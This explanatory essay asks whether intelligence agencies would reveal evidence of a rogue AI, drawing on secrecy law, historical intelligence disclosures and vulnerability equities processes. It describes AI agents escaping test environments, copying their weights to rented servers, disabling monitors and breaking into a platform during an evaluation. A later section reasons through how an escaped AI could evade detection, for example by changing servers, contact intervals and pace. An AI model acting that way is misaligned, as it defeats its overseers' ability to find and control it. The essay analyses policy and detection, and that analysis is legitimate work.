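# Would intelligence agencies reveal evidence of rogue AI? The incentives for secrecy and for disclosure

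## What an agency might see, and how it becomes secret

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts in the world outside the control of its developer or operator, without a person directing it to do so. Intelligence agencies read foreign communications and break into foreign computer networks, so one of them might well notice such a system before anyone else. If the system were running inside a closed laboratory abroad, or on servers its developer did not know about, an agency might be the only body to notice it. Whether the agency would then tell the public, or even the companies and governments best placed to act, depends on secrecy law and on what its officials expect to lose or gain from disclosure.

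The public record has no case of an agency withholding or declassifying a sighting, meaning information which suggests that a rogue AI exists or is active. Arguments about what agencies would do therefore rely on how they have treated other secrets, and each comparison fits rogue AI only in some respects.

### Rogue AI and control incidents

Most official warnings about AI concern people who misuse it. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke largely about terrorists and hostile states in his annual speech in October 2026. CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he worried AI might make fairly unsophisticated attackers more capable. Blaise Metreweli, who runs the foreign intelligence service MI6, warned in December 2026 of rogue actors using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, as ABC News reported in *British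 spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). The rogue actors in her warning are people, and people are also behind many attacks by AI agents, which are models with software tools that let them carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent that a criminal sends against a hospital's network is the criminal's weapon, even if it runs unsupervised.

Three US agencies drew this line formally in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codes, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its central term is the "SI control incident", in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach limits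 the operator has written down or implied. These limits may define the task or keep a human in oversight of it. An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys text planted by an attacker, or someone deliberately builds a hidden trigger into a model, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. They also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

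"SI" is short for "super intelligence", a term President Trump prefers to AI, according to AFP's *Could AI escape human control?* Federal bodies have adopted it in their documents and names, such as the NSA's new Super Intelligence Security Center. This can mislead readers, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that outperforms people at every intellectual task, while the agencies use their phrase for agents that companies are already training.

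In its press release on the guidance, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. Unlike the formal definition, that wording would cover an agent hijacked by an attacker and would exclude an incident that never affected anything beyond the developer's own machines. The formal definition is more useful here because it matters a great deal whether a person gave the order.

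Even so, a control incident differs from a rogue AI. An agent that switches off a monitor during a test, and that engineers stop a minute later, has caused a control incident without escaping in any serious sense. A rogue AI, on the other hand, might have no operator left. Suppose a model copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to rented servers and kept working there. The copying would be a control incident at the original laboratory, but an agency that found the servers three months later would see a system with no operator setting limits it could breach. NIST, NSA and CISA recognize this risk and advise developers to pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy weights or run a model unmonitored.

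A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control, prepared for a debate in January 2026, distinguishes passive loss from active loss. Loss is passive when people stop supervising systems that have become too fast or too opaque to follow, and active when a system undermines supervision. Active loss can be intended, if someone designs a system to be hard to control, or unintended, if training gives the system the wrong goals. An agency is unlikely to intercept evidence of passive loss, which from outside looks like an ordinary office relying too much on its software. It would probably treat intended active loss as an attack because someone is responsible for it, which leaves unintended active loss as the hard case.

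### Four routes to a sighting

An agency watching a foreign network may see an AI's behaviour or hear people talk about it, but it has to infer that no one ordered the behaviour. How reliable that inference is depends on the agency's access.

Suppose first that an agency intercepts messages between engineers at a foreign laboratory, who write that an AI agent has left its test environment and that they cannot find all the copies. The messages would show what the staff believe, including their belief that nobody told the agent to leave, which an outside observer could hardly learn any other way. But the staff could be wrong. They may have missed a colleague's sabotage or an intruder, and a manager reporting to superiors has reasons to blame the AI for a human mistake, or to describe the AI's own action as a human mistake. Intercepts also tend to be incomplete, with attachments missing.

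An implant, software that an agency hides on someone else's machines, can provide more direct evidence. On the operator's systems, it might copy the agent's instructions, activity logs and any written reasoning, and an analyst could then compare what the agent was told with what it did. On a third party's network, the same implant would show much less: stolen passwords, files moving at night, and activity too fast for a person to carry out manually. A criminal gang using AI agents would leave very similar traces.

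A case involving human hackers shows how much an agency's vantage point matters. The Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk reported in *de Volkskrant* in January 2018 that his country's intelligence service had entered the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014. The service had also taken over a security camera in the corridor outside the group's room, so it could see who came to work. Few agencies get a view like that, and for a rogue AI they would want evidence that is even harder to get, showing that no person was directing it, either on site or remotely.

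A sighting could also come from a partner service. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand routinely share signals intelligence, and other countries share by arrangement. A partner's report often contains only a conclusion and a guarded description of the source, so the receiving agency may be unable to test the claim. Two partners who seem to confirm each other may also be relying on the same source.

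The last route is for the company itself to notify the government, which is one of the ten practices in the October 2026 guidance. A developer can hand over the instructions, the logs and the model, so this route gives the richest evidence on whether anyone told the AI to do what it did. But it covers only what the developer noticed, and the developer has a reputation to protect. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a committee of British MPs on 13 October 2026 that more rogue incidents involving its systems might come to light, so a company's notifications may be incomplete. Agencies and developers also have contact outside formal notices. ABC News quoted Metreweli as saying of MI6 that "we're with the labs", and that this gave the service an "unusual and privileged view".

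An agency would probably combine these routes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources in its assessments. Combining sources improves an assessment but makes it harder to release. If a paragraph relies on nine public facts and one intercept, the agency must remove the intercept before publishing it, and the remaining facts may not support the conclusion.

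### What agencies have said about the risk

In his annual threat speech of 16 October 2025, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, discussed "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human oversight and control. He called these the next frontier. Holden (2025) reported for Reuters that he had first described present uses of AI, including terrorists' propaganda and reconnaissance, states' election interference and cyberattacks, and the security services' own work. McCallum said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and called himself broadly an optimist about technology. But he thought it would be reckless to ignore the harm an AI system might cause without ever having "meant" to, and he said the public would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute to be thinking about it already.

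The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) uses the word "rogue" in its account of McCallum's speech, but the remarks it quotes do not. McCallum described the danger as a future one, which matched expert opinion at the time. For the debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library still wrote that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control. That claim looked much weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

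By October 2026 McCallum's tone had changed, and he treated AI as a risk in itself as well as something people could misuse, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said human history had given "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) quotes him as saying that after 30 years of weighing threat reports he was "not easy to alarm". He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with staff from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC. Constantin reports that the centre is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers one agreed account, since departments might otherwise offer conflicting ones. If a British agency ever finds evidence of rogue AI, officials will probably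 debate what it means at this centre.

Metreweli went further in December 2026. She said AI was about to begin improving itself recursively, with each generation of systems building a better one, and that mechanisms had to exist to keep the results within human control. CIA director John Ratcliffe gave a milder reply the same day. According to AFP, he emphasized what AI could do for medicine and for food and water supplies, and said it needed proper direction, like any technology.

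Neither British chief reported a case of rogue AI in any of these remarks, but a chief who knew of a secret case could have given the same speech. The darkening tone isn't strong evidence of a secret case either, because the public events of 2026 are enough to explain why a security chief would sound more worried than a year earlier.

### How a sighting becomes secret in the United States

The US classification system is based mainly on presidential orders. Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, and neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden replaced it. But a president can replace it by signing a new order, so it is worth checking that a particular clause still stands before relying on it at the end of 2026.

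Under the 2009 text the power to classify something for the first time belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials who hold it by designation or delegation. Such an official must find that four conditions hold:

- the official has the authority to classify;
- the government owns, produced or controls the information;
- the information falls into a listed category, such as intelligence sources and methods, foreign government information, or scientific matters relating to national security;
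- unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way the official can identify or describe.

Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its disclosure to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, the order requires them to leave it unclassified.

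This test is demanding on paper, but most classified documents never go through it, because the order also provides for derivative classification, under which anyone who summarises or quotes classified material carries its markings over into the new document. If an NSA analyst reads in an intercepted message that a foreign laboratory has lost control of an AI agent, the intercept is already marked, and the analyst's report and the briefing based on it take the same marking. The sighting is secret from the start, without the analyst weighing whether the world should know, and somebody has to make a deliberate effort to disclose it.

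The route therefore matters more than the content. An intercept or an implant brings sources and methods into play at once. With a partner's report the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure would do damage, and in practice the partner expects a say before anyone releases it. A company's notification is different. The government may classify its own analysis of what the company sent, but the company's logs do not become state secrets merely because an agency has a copy, and ordinarily the company remains free to publish them. (Nuclear weapons are the exception in American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain design information secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.)

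The order also bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. This would be relevant if evidence showed that an American company's model was at large and that an American agency had been slow to notice. But the ban is weaker than it seems, because it depends on the official's purpose, and an official who wants to avoid embarrassment will often have a genuine source to protect as well.

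In exceptional cases, information that still meets the test for secrecy should be declassified because the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. The agency head or a senior official has discretion over this decision, and the clause gives no one a right to challenge it in court. A separate provision lets an agency head share classified information with people who lack clearance when there is an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland, and the information stays classified afterwards. If a rogue AI were attacking a power grid, for example, an agency could lawfully brief the grid's engineers the same day.

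Sources and methods are also protected by statute, independently of the order. The National Security Act of 1947 made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting them from unauthorised disclosure, and in 2004 Congress gave that duty to the new Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The Supreme Court read the duty very broadly in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters had used the Freedom of Information Act to seek the names of researchers and institutions that worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour. The Court rejected a lower court's ruling that "intelligence source" covered only people whose information the agency could not have obtained without promising confidentiality. It held that a source is anyone who provides, or is engaged to provide, information the agency needs for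 its foreign intelligence work, and that the director may also withhold harmless-looking details that could help an outsider identify the source. Thurgood Marshall and William Brennan agreed with the result but thought the majority's definition was broader than necessary.

Many of the MKULTRA researchers worked at private American institutions. By the same reasoning, an AI company that told the CIA about a loose AI agent abroad might count as an intelligence source, and the agency could refuse to name it. *Sims* makes it very hard for an outsider to force the release of a sighting, but it leaves the decision with the director and does not stop the government from releasing one. The statute targets unauthorised disclosure, and the order allows the Director of National Intelligence to declassify intelligence after consulting the agency it came from.

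On 4 October 2026 Trump named the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a federal task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI while protecting the interests of Americans. Clayton therefore has a legal duty to guard the sources behind any evidence of rogue AI, the power to declassify that evidence, and a mandate to keep the American industry ahead. This could speed a warning, since the task force is meant to talk to AI companies and infrastructure providers, and Clayton would not need to persuade another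 department to listen. But he would also be deciding whether to disclose evidence that might hurt an industry he is answerable for.

### The British equivalents

In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for present or former members of the intelligence services to disclose, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure did damage. They do have to show this for most other civil servants, although for some kinds of intelligence material the nature of the document can be enough. The Act has no public-interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had passed documents to a newspaper. A GCHQ officer who believed the country urgently needed to know about a rogue AI would have to persuade superiors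 or a minister to authorise the disclosure.

When outsiders ask about intelligence operations, the long-standing practice of British governments is to "neither confirm nor deny" any claim. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 also lets public bodies refuse to say whether they hold information from the intelligence services. American agencies give a similar reply, known as a Glomar response after a CIA ship whose mission the agency would not discuss. The practice works only if officials also follow it when they have nothing to hide. If they denied some claims, refusing to deny another would look like an admission. A journalist who asked MI5 whether it had ever seen a rogue AI should therefore expect the same answer whether or not it had.

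## The case for secrecy: protecting sources and methods

Since the law leaves the decision with officials, a lot depends on what they expect to lose by publishing. Most intelligence officers would say the main loss is the source. An agency may spend years getting into a foreign network or recruiting someone who works there, and it wants to use that access for many purposes. If it gives up the access to warn about one rogue AI, it may miss the next one, or a planned attack that has nothing to do with AI. People who hold this view can agree that the public would benefit from the warning, but they think this would be a one-time benefit and that the agency would feel the loss for years.

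An internal NSA history, *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), says that revealing codebreaking secrets is "immensely damaging to future intelligence and warfighting capability".

### How a published fact exposes its source

Suppose an agency has been reading a foreign laboratory's internal messages and learns that an AI agent has copied itself out of a test environment. The agency publishes one sentence saying that the AI agent escaped on 3 March and that staff have found four copies. The laboratory's security officer can use those details to narrow down the agency's source.

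The officer would start with the people who knew. Perhaps 60 people had heard that a test went wrong, 14 knew that the agent had left the network, and nine knew the date. The leaked number of copies could narrow the list, especially if it was wrong. If an engineer wrote "four" in a group chat one morning and corrected it to five by phone an hour later, then whoever passed on "four" probably got it from the chat. The officer would then check where the chat was stored and read. If it ran on one server and two people also read it on their phones, the leak came from a participant, the server or one of the phones, and the officer could examine each.

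Each added detail makes a source easier to identify. If each published detail rules out two-thirds of the remaining suspects, three details reduce 60 people to about two. This is why agencies guard facts that look harmless on their own, and the Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims*. Even a vague report shows whom an agency is watching, and no amount of vetting removes that risk, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026).

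The laboratory could also cut off the source without identifying it, by replacing the server, restricting knowledge of the incident to five people, and having them talk only in a room without phones. While copies of the agent were still at large, the agency would then be unable to find out whether the staff had caught the fifth one or whether a person had ordered the escape. Or the laboratory might find the implant, leave it running, and feed it false messages. If managers suspected a human informant, they might have an innocent engineer arrested.

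The agency can reduce these risks by using less precise wording, such as "in early March" and "several copies", or by waiting until more people know. But if the agent is spreading, waiting gives it time to spread further.

### The Arcos affair

In 1927 the British government exposed one of its best sources by quoting from it. The Government Code and Cypher School, the forerunner of GCHQ, had been reading Soviet diplomatic telegrams for most of the decade. Police suspected that spies were working from the London building that Arcos, a Soviet trading company, shared with the Soviet Trade Delegation. On 12 May police raided the building to look for a missing confidential document. They didn't find it, but they found a cipher clerk burning papers, a list of secret addresses for Communist parties abroad, and letters to Communist organisations in Britain and America.

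Boksa recounts that the government then turned to Soviet telegrams it had decrypted, partly to cover its embarrassment over the raid. On 24 May, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the House of Commons that the case against Moscow "does not depend upon inference" and read out several of the telegrams (Hansard, 1927). In one, dated 12 November 1926, Moscow told its representative in Peking that Mikhail Borodin, whom Soviet diplomats had described as a private citizen, was to take his orders directly from Moscow. In another, dated 1 April 1927, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London asked for material to use in a campaign against British policy in China. In a third, dated 13 April, the chargé doubted that anyone would raid the embassy but suggested that it stop posting certain documents for a while. Baldwin then announced that Britain would break off diplomatic relations unless the House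 objected.

Soviet officials could easily work out that their telegrams had been decoded. Baldwin had given dates, senders and recipients, so a clerk could compare his words with the file copies. The telegrams had travelled between London and Moscow and between Moscow and Peking, so a traitor in the London embassy could not account for all of them. While reading the April telegram, Baldwin remarked that "there is one word missing". A stolen copy would have had the word, so the gap pointed to codebreaking.

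MPs wanted still more, and David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, asked the government to print the main document in full, including the headings that indicated where it came from. Baldwin agreed. The government later published intercepted telegrams in a White Paper. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls this publication counter-productive because the Soviets changed their encryption.

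The change exploited a weakness in how codebreakers worked. A Soviet clerk first used a codebook to turn words into groups of digits, then added a second string of digits, called an additive, from a printed table. If two messages used the same stretch of additive, a codebreaker could subtract one from the other, digit by digit, and the additive cancelled out:

(P₁ + K) − (P₂ + K) = P₁ − P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two coded messages and K is the additive. With enough overlapping messages, the codebreaker could reconstruct both the table and the codebook. *Experiences 1920-1939*, by the British codebreaker John Tiltman, describes how his group in India did this to read Soviet messages to Kabul and Tashkent. The additives were 1,000 groups long, and clerks reused them enough for his group to keep solving them until the summer of 1928. That year the Soviets introduced one-time pads, sheets of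 additive that a clerk is supposed to use once and destroy. Soviet clerks could use each pad twice, but two messages gave far too little overlap, and Tiltman's group was "hardly able to read anything at all".

Boksa, citing the historian Christopher Andrew, reports that Britain could read hardly any high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic for the next twenty years. Alastair Denniston, the head of the codebreaking school, wrote bitterly that Baldwin's government had found it "necessary to compromise our work beyond question".

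It is less certain how much of this loss Baldwin caused. Tiltman's group kept reading Soviet messages for about a year after the speech, and his account of the new pads does not mention the speech. The delay may only reflect the time needed to print pads and carry them to distant posts. But the Soviets had changed their ciphers several times earlier in the 1920s, and they might eventually have adopted pads anyway. Baldwin at least gave them a strong reason to hurry. He was trying to justify a diplomatic decision, whereas a warning about a rogue AI might prevent harm, which could make a similar loss worth accepting.

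The NSA history describes a disclosure from the same period whose effects took even longer to appear. In August 1925 Admiral Reginald Hall, who had run British naval intelligence during the First World War, let the American lawyer Amos Peaslee read more than 10,000 decrypted German messages. Peaslee was looking for proof that German agents had caused the Black Tom explosion, which destroyed an American munitions depot in 1916. He copied 264 messages and gave them to the German government in March 1927 as part of a lawsuit. Within weeks, the German army and foreign office started urgent work on better ciphers, including an Enigma machine with a plugboard. British codebreakers noticed nothing in German traffic at the time.

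The history probably overstates the role of Peaslee's copies. Winston Churchill had already written in 1923 about Britain's use of a captured German naval codebook, and the German navy was using a form of Enigma by 1926. But the delay between disclosure and damage is still a problem for anyone who favours openness, because an agency that publishes a secret and sees no reaction the following month can't conclude that it has lost nothing.

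### The Navy's videos

An agency sometimes withholds a picture mainly to hide what its camera can do. In April 2020 the US Navy officially released three videos of unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. The next day John Greenewald, who runs the government records website The Black Vault, asked for all the others. The Navy refused in September 2022. The Black Vault's *U.S. Navy Says ALL UAP/UFO Videos Are Classified And Exempt From Release* quotes the refusal letter, in which a Navy official wrote that release "will harm national security" because it might give adversaries valuable information about "operations, vulnerabilities, and/or capabilities". The official added that the Navy could not separate any part of the videos for release.

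That May, Scott Bray, the deputy director of naval intelligence, had already told Congress that the Navy had to keep rival militaries from learning "exactly what we are able to see or understand" and from working out how its analysts reached their conclusions (House Intelligence Committee, *Unidentified Aerial Phenomena*, transcript, 2022). The Pentagon's UAP office, AARO (2025), gives the example of a fighter pilot who photographs a soda can with the aircraft's camera. Officials might classify the picture because its resolution and metadata show what the camera can do, and an adversary who knew that could work out how to avoid the camera. The office says that officials often classify images of birds and balloons for the same reason.

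The risk is greatest if the adversary owns the object. A foreign navy that flew a drone past an American ship knows the drone's size and where it was at each moment, so it could use a published video to measure how well the American sensor performed. Similarly, a foreign laboratory whose agent escaped could compare a published log of the agent's activity with its own complete log to see which machines the agency was watching and which it had missed.

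The government has released a lot of UFO footage since 2022. President Trump announced in February 2026 that he would order the release of UFO files, and the Pentagon has published them in batches since 8 May (Department of War, *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)*, 2026). The first batch had 162 items, including recent footage from military pilots (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Releases UFO Files for Americans to Decide What's Real*, 2026). A video in the November batch shows an object near a Navy vessel in the Middle East (Richardson, *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*, 2026). Officials still blacked out eyewitnesses' identities, the locations of government facilities, and sensitive details of military sites (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Begins Release of UAP Files*).

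These releases make the Navy's blanket refusal look excessive, since the government can evidently publish some military footage after removing sensitive parts. But the refusal may still have been right for some videos. The public can't easily check how many of the videos the Navy withheld in 2022 have since been released, and a foreign military that learned something useful from the footage would have no reason to say so.

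### The partner's veto

An agency may also want to publish intelligence supplied by an ally, but the ally keeps control over its further use. Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's justice secretary, referred to this as the "so-called control principle" in a Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, *Justice and Security Green Paper Debate*, 2011). If the NSA told GCHQ about a rogue AI on a Chinese network, GCHQ would need American consent before passing the details to a British power company or the public.

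Agencies follow this rule because they want to keep receiving intelligence. The British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wrote in *Green Paper on Justice and Security* (2011) that if Britain does not keep its partners' secrets, "we won't get given any". The committee had in mind the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. In 2010 an English court published a short summary of what American agencies had told Britain about his treatment. The summary identified no informant or collection method, but the office of the US Director of National Intelligence still said it deeply regretted the decision. In 2012 the UK government wrote that some allies had already taken measures to regulate or restrict what they shared.

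This threat has limits. The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law (2012) pointed out that the government itself did not expect such disclosures to stop partners from passing on direct life-saving information. An alert that a rogue AI was about to disable hospitals would surely qualify. The partner would also have reason to consent to a wider warning if its own hospitals were at risk. The veto is more likely to hold back supporting detail, such as where the system came from and how the partner found it. A report that draws on four partners may also need consent from all four, which could take days.

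Agencies within one government have similar vetoes over each other. AARO has to ask the office that created a video to declassify it. AARO's former head, Sean Kirkpatrick, explained in The War Zone's *Balloons, No UFOs, Found By Satellites* that he also had to make sure a video didn't reveal why an aircraft was where it was or what it was looking at.

### A rogue AI could read the announcement

Any intelligence target can read about its detection in the news and respond, but a rogue AI might respond faster. The Soviets had to print one-time pads and deliver them to their posts, which took time. An AI agent with internet access might read an agency's statement within minutes and change its behaviour before defenders had done anything, and every running copy could do the same. Sending the alert privately would help only if the system was not already reading the recipients' email.

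No public case exists to test this, so any answer has to rest on reasoning about which signs such a system could change. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the signs of an intrusion by how much trouble it causes intruders when defenders learn to recognise them. File fingerprints and internet addresses rank lowest, because intruders can replace them with almost no effort. Tools are harder to replace, and habits of working are hardest, because people have to learn new ones.

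The signs that are easy for a human intruder to change would be at least as easy for an AI agent to change. The agent could move to a different server, rename its accounts, or slow down to a human pace. It might also change the signs Bianco considers hard to change fairly easily, since it could write a new tool in an hour and wouldn't need weeks of practice to use it. If an agency revealed that it recognised the system by the regular interval at which its copies contacted each other, the copies could start using random intervals the same day. The argument for secrecy seems strong for signs like these.

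The system would have much more trouble hiding its physical needs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and needs a cluster of specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Somebody owns those chips and pays for the electricity. The system could move to another data centre, but it would have to transfer the weights and find a way to pay for computing there. It could switch to a smaller model, but it would probably become less capable. Its weights would also be hard to disguise, because defenders who found a copy could compare it with the developer's original. Retraining the model enough to defeat that comparison would take more computing power.

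An agency could ask cloud companies to look for unexplained use of large chip clusters without losing much if the AI found out, since the AI would still need the chips. The agency would also lose little if the AI learned about evidence it had already copied, because the AI couldn't alter the copies.

Disclosure might also help later systems evade detection. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a detailed account of how an agency caught one rogue AI could end up in the training data of another. This is a reason to be careful about publishing detection methods even after an incident is over, but a much weaker reason to hide that the incident happened.

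### Why officials classify too much

Officials also have personal reasons to prefer secrecy. In the United States, an official who discloses communications intelligence without permission can go to prison for up to ten years, and even a lesser breach can end a career. An official who marks a harmless paragraph Secret usually faces no penalty, although the 2009 executive order allows agencies to punish people who knowingly classify information improperly. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 similarly found that officials risked penalties for sharing information and got few rewards for it.

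Analysts would have a reason to delay disclosure from the first sighting of a rogue AI. An analyst who isn't sure whether an intruder is an AI or a criminal gang can always wait for more evidence. If the analyst recommends publication and the agency loses a source, colleagues will know whom to blame, whereas many people share the responsibility if everyone waits and the AI later does damage.

Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence (2022), had a legal duty to protect sources, yet she gave the strongest testimony that agencies keep too much secret. She wrote to two senators that deficiencies in the classification system "undermine our national security" by slowing the sharing of information with partners, oversight bodies and the public. Nextgov's *U.S. Spy Chief Reiterates ‘Overclassification’ Concerns* (2022) reports that she told a Senate committee the same thing in May 2022.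 More than two years later, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2024) published a letter in which the same two senators were still asking President Biden to revise the classification order.

Because agencies over-classify information, a Top Secret marking on a sighting of rogue AI would be weak evidence that publishing it would do grave damage. The sighting might still be unsafe to publish.

### Sources that cost little to expose

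Critics of secrecy can accept that disclosure exposes sources but question how much a given source is worth. The loss depends on how likely publication is to end the agency's access and how much future intelligence from that access the agency couldn't get elsewhere, and for some sources it is close to zero.

An agency may lose no future reports by publishing evidence from an old source, for example if the laboratory has already shut down the server that held the agency's implant. But publication can still reveal a method that remains in use. The messages that Peaslee gave to Germany were about ten years old, yet according to the NSA, the Germans still learned from them that their ciphers had been weak. An agency that has used the same type of implant in thirty other places would have to consider the risk to all thirty.

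An agency also loses less when a source is exposed if another source provides the same information. If it can read the laboratory's messages through both a server and a telephone network, it may be able to give up one of them. But a frightened laboratory might replace everything at once, so the second source is a good reserve only if it would survive that.

Disclosure does the least harm when other people can already see what is being revealed. In its refusal letter, the Navy acknowledged that officially releasing the three earlier videos had caused no further damage because they had already leaked and been widely discussed in public. The Navy also had little reason to hide what an ordinary camera could do. At the 2022 hearing, Bray showed footage of flashing triangles that a Navy crew had recorded with night-vision goggles and an ordinary single-lens reflex camera, and he explained how that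 combination made drones look triangular.

A rogue AI that left its laboratory would often be visible in this way, because it would rent servers from companies and leave traces on the networks it broke into. An agency that learned of it from an intercept could ask a cloud provider to check certain machines, then publish what the provider found. The laboratory would have trouble telling whether the agency had been reading its messages or the provider had noticed strange traffic. This wouldn't work if every copy had stayed inside the laboratory's own network. The intercepted messages might then be the only evidence, and the agency couldn't publish the details without risking its access.

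## The case for secrecy: equities reviews and the offensive value of AI

An agency may also keep a sighting secret because it can use what it has found. Signals intelligence agencies both protect networks and break into them, so a discovery that would help a hospital defend itself may also help the agency attack someone else. Officials call these competing interests equities. The United States and Britain have both published procedures for weighing them when an agency discovers a software flaw. These procedures are the best public guide to how officials decide whether to share a secret they could use.

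### How the American process works

The US procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, dates from 2010 and covers zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. In November 2017 the Trump administration published an unclassified charter for it, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern at the time about hacking tools that had escaped government control and contributed to attacks in the United States and abroad. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable" and "overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

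A review begins when an agency learns of a flaw that is new to the government and not publicly known. The agency notifies a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with an interest has five more business days to agree or object. If the agencies can't agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the software maker within seven business days. If the government keeps the flaw secret, the board reviews the decision every year.

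The board's ten members are the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the White House budget office, the CIA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through Justice. Intelligence agencies therefore don't have a majority, but the other members usually depend on the agency that found the flaw to explain how it could be used.

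Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these against the intelligence the flaw could produce, whether another tool would do the same job, and whether disclosure would expose sources and methods. They also consider relations with companies and allies. The charter doesn't say how much weight each factor should get, so two conscientious officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same flaw.

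Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he thought the government might need to use some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". A rogue AI could fit that description. If one were running on rented servers abroad, an agency might need an unpatched flaw in those servers to watch it or shut it down. Even an official concerned only with rogue AI would therefore have a reason to keep some flaws secret.

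Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can also restrict what the government discloses. In 2016 the FBI bought a tool to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw the tool exploited for review, because it had bought only the use of the tool and did not know how the flaw worked.

### What the published figures leave out

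In 2019 Congress required by law annual figures on the process, some of them public. Early in 2025 Senator Ron Wyden's office released a one-page report for the 2023 fiscal year, which the journalist Kim Zetter described as the first of its kind. The government had disclosed 39 flaws. Ten of them had been through the process in earlier years, so the government had presumably kept those secret for a while before disclosing them.

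The page doesn't say how many flaws the government kept, so the share it disclosed that year could be about 91 percent, if it kept four, or about 9 percent, if it kept 400. In 2015, the NSA announced that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. But it did not say when it had disclosed them. An agency could use a flaw for three years, report it after finding a better one, and still count it as disclosed.

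### The British version

GCHQ published its own procedure, *The Equities Process*, in November 2018. It also presumes that disclosure serves the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw first. If the panel thinks there is a case for keeping a flaw secret, an Equity Board with members from other parts of government decides, and hard cases can go to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary. The board reviews every flaw it keeps secret at least once a year.

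The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the system, which gives someone with a defensive job more formal influence than anyone in a similar job has in the American version. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the same organisation does both the spying and the defending. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, scrutinises the process from outside. GCHQ does not normally put flaws through the process if a partner has already reviewed and shared them, or if the maker no longer supports the software and nobody would issue a fix.

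### EternalBlue and the forged certificates

The best-known flaw that the NSA kept secret was in an old Windows protocol for sharing files. An attacker on the same network could use it to take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. The NSA exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue, and one former employee compared using the tool to "fishing with dynamite". Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in *The Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

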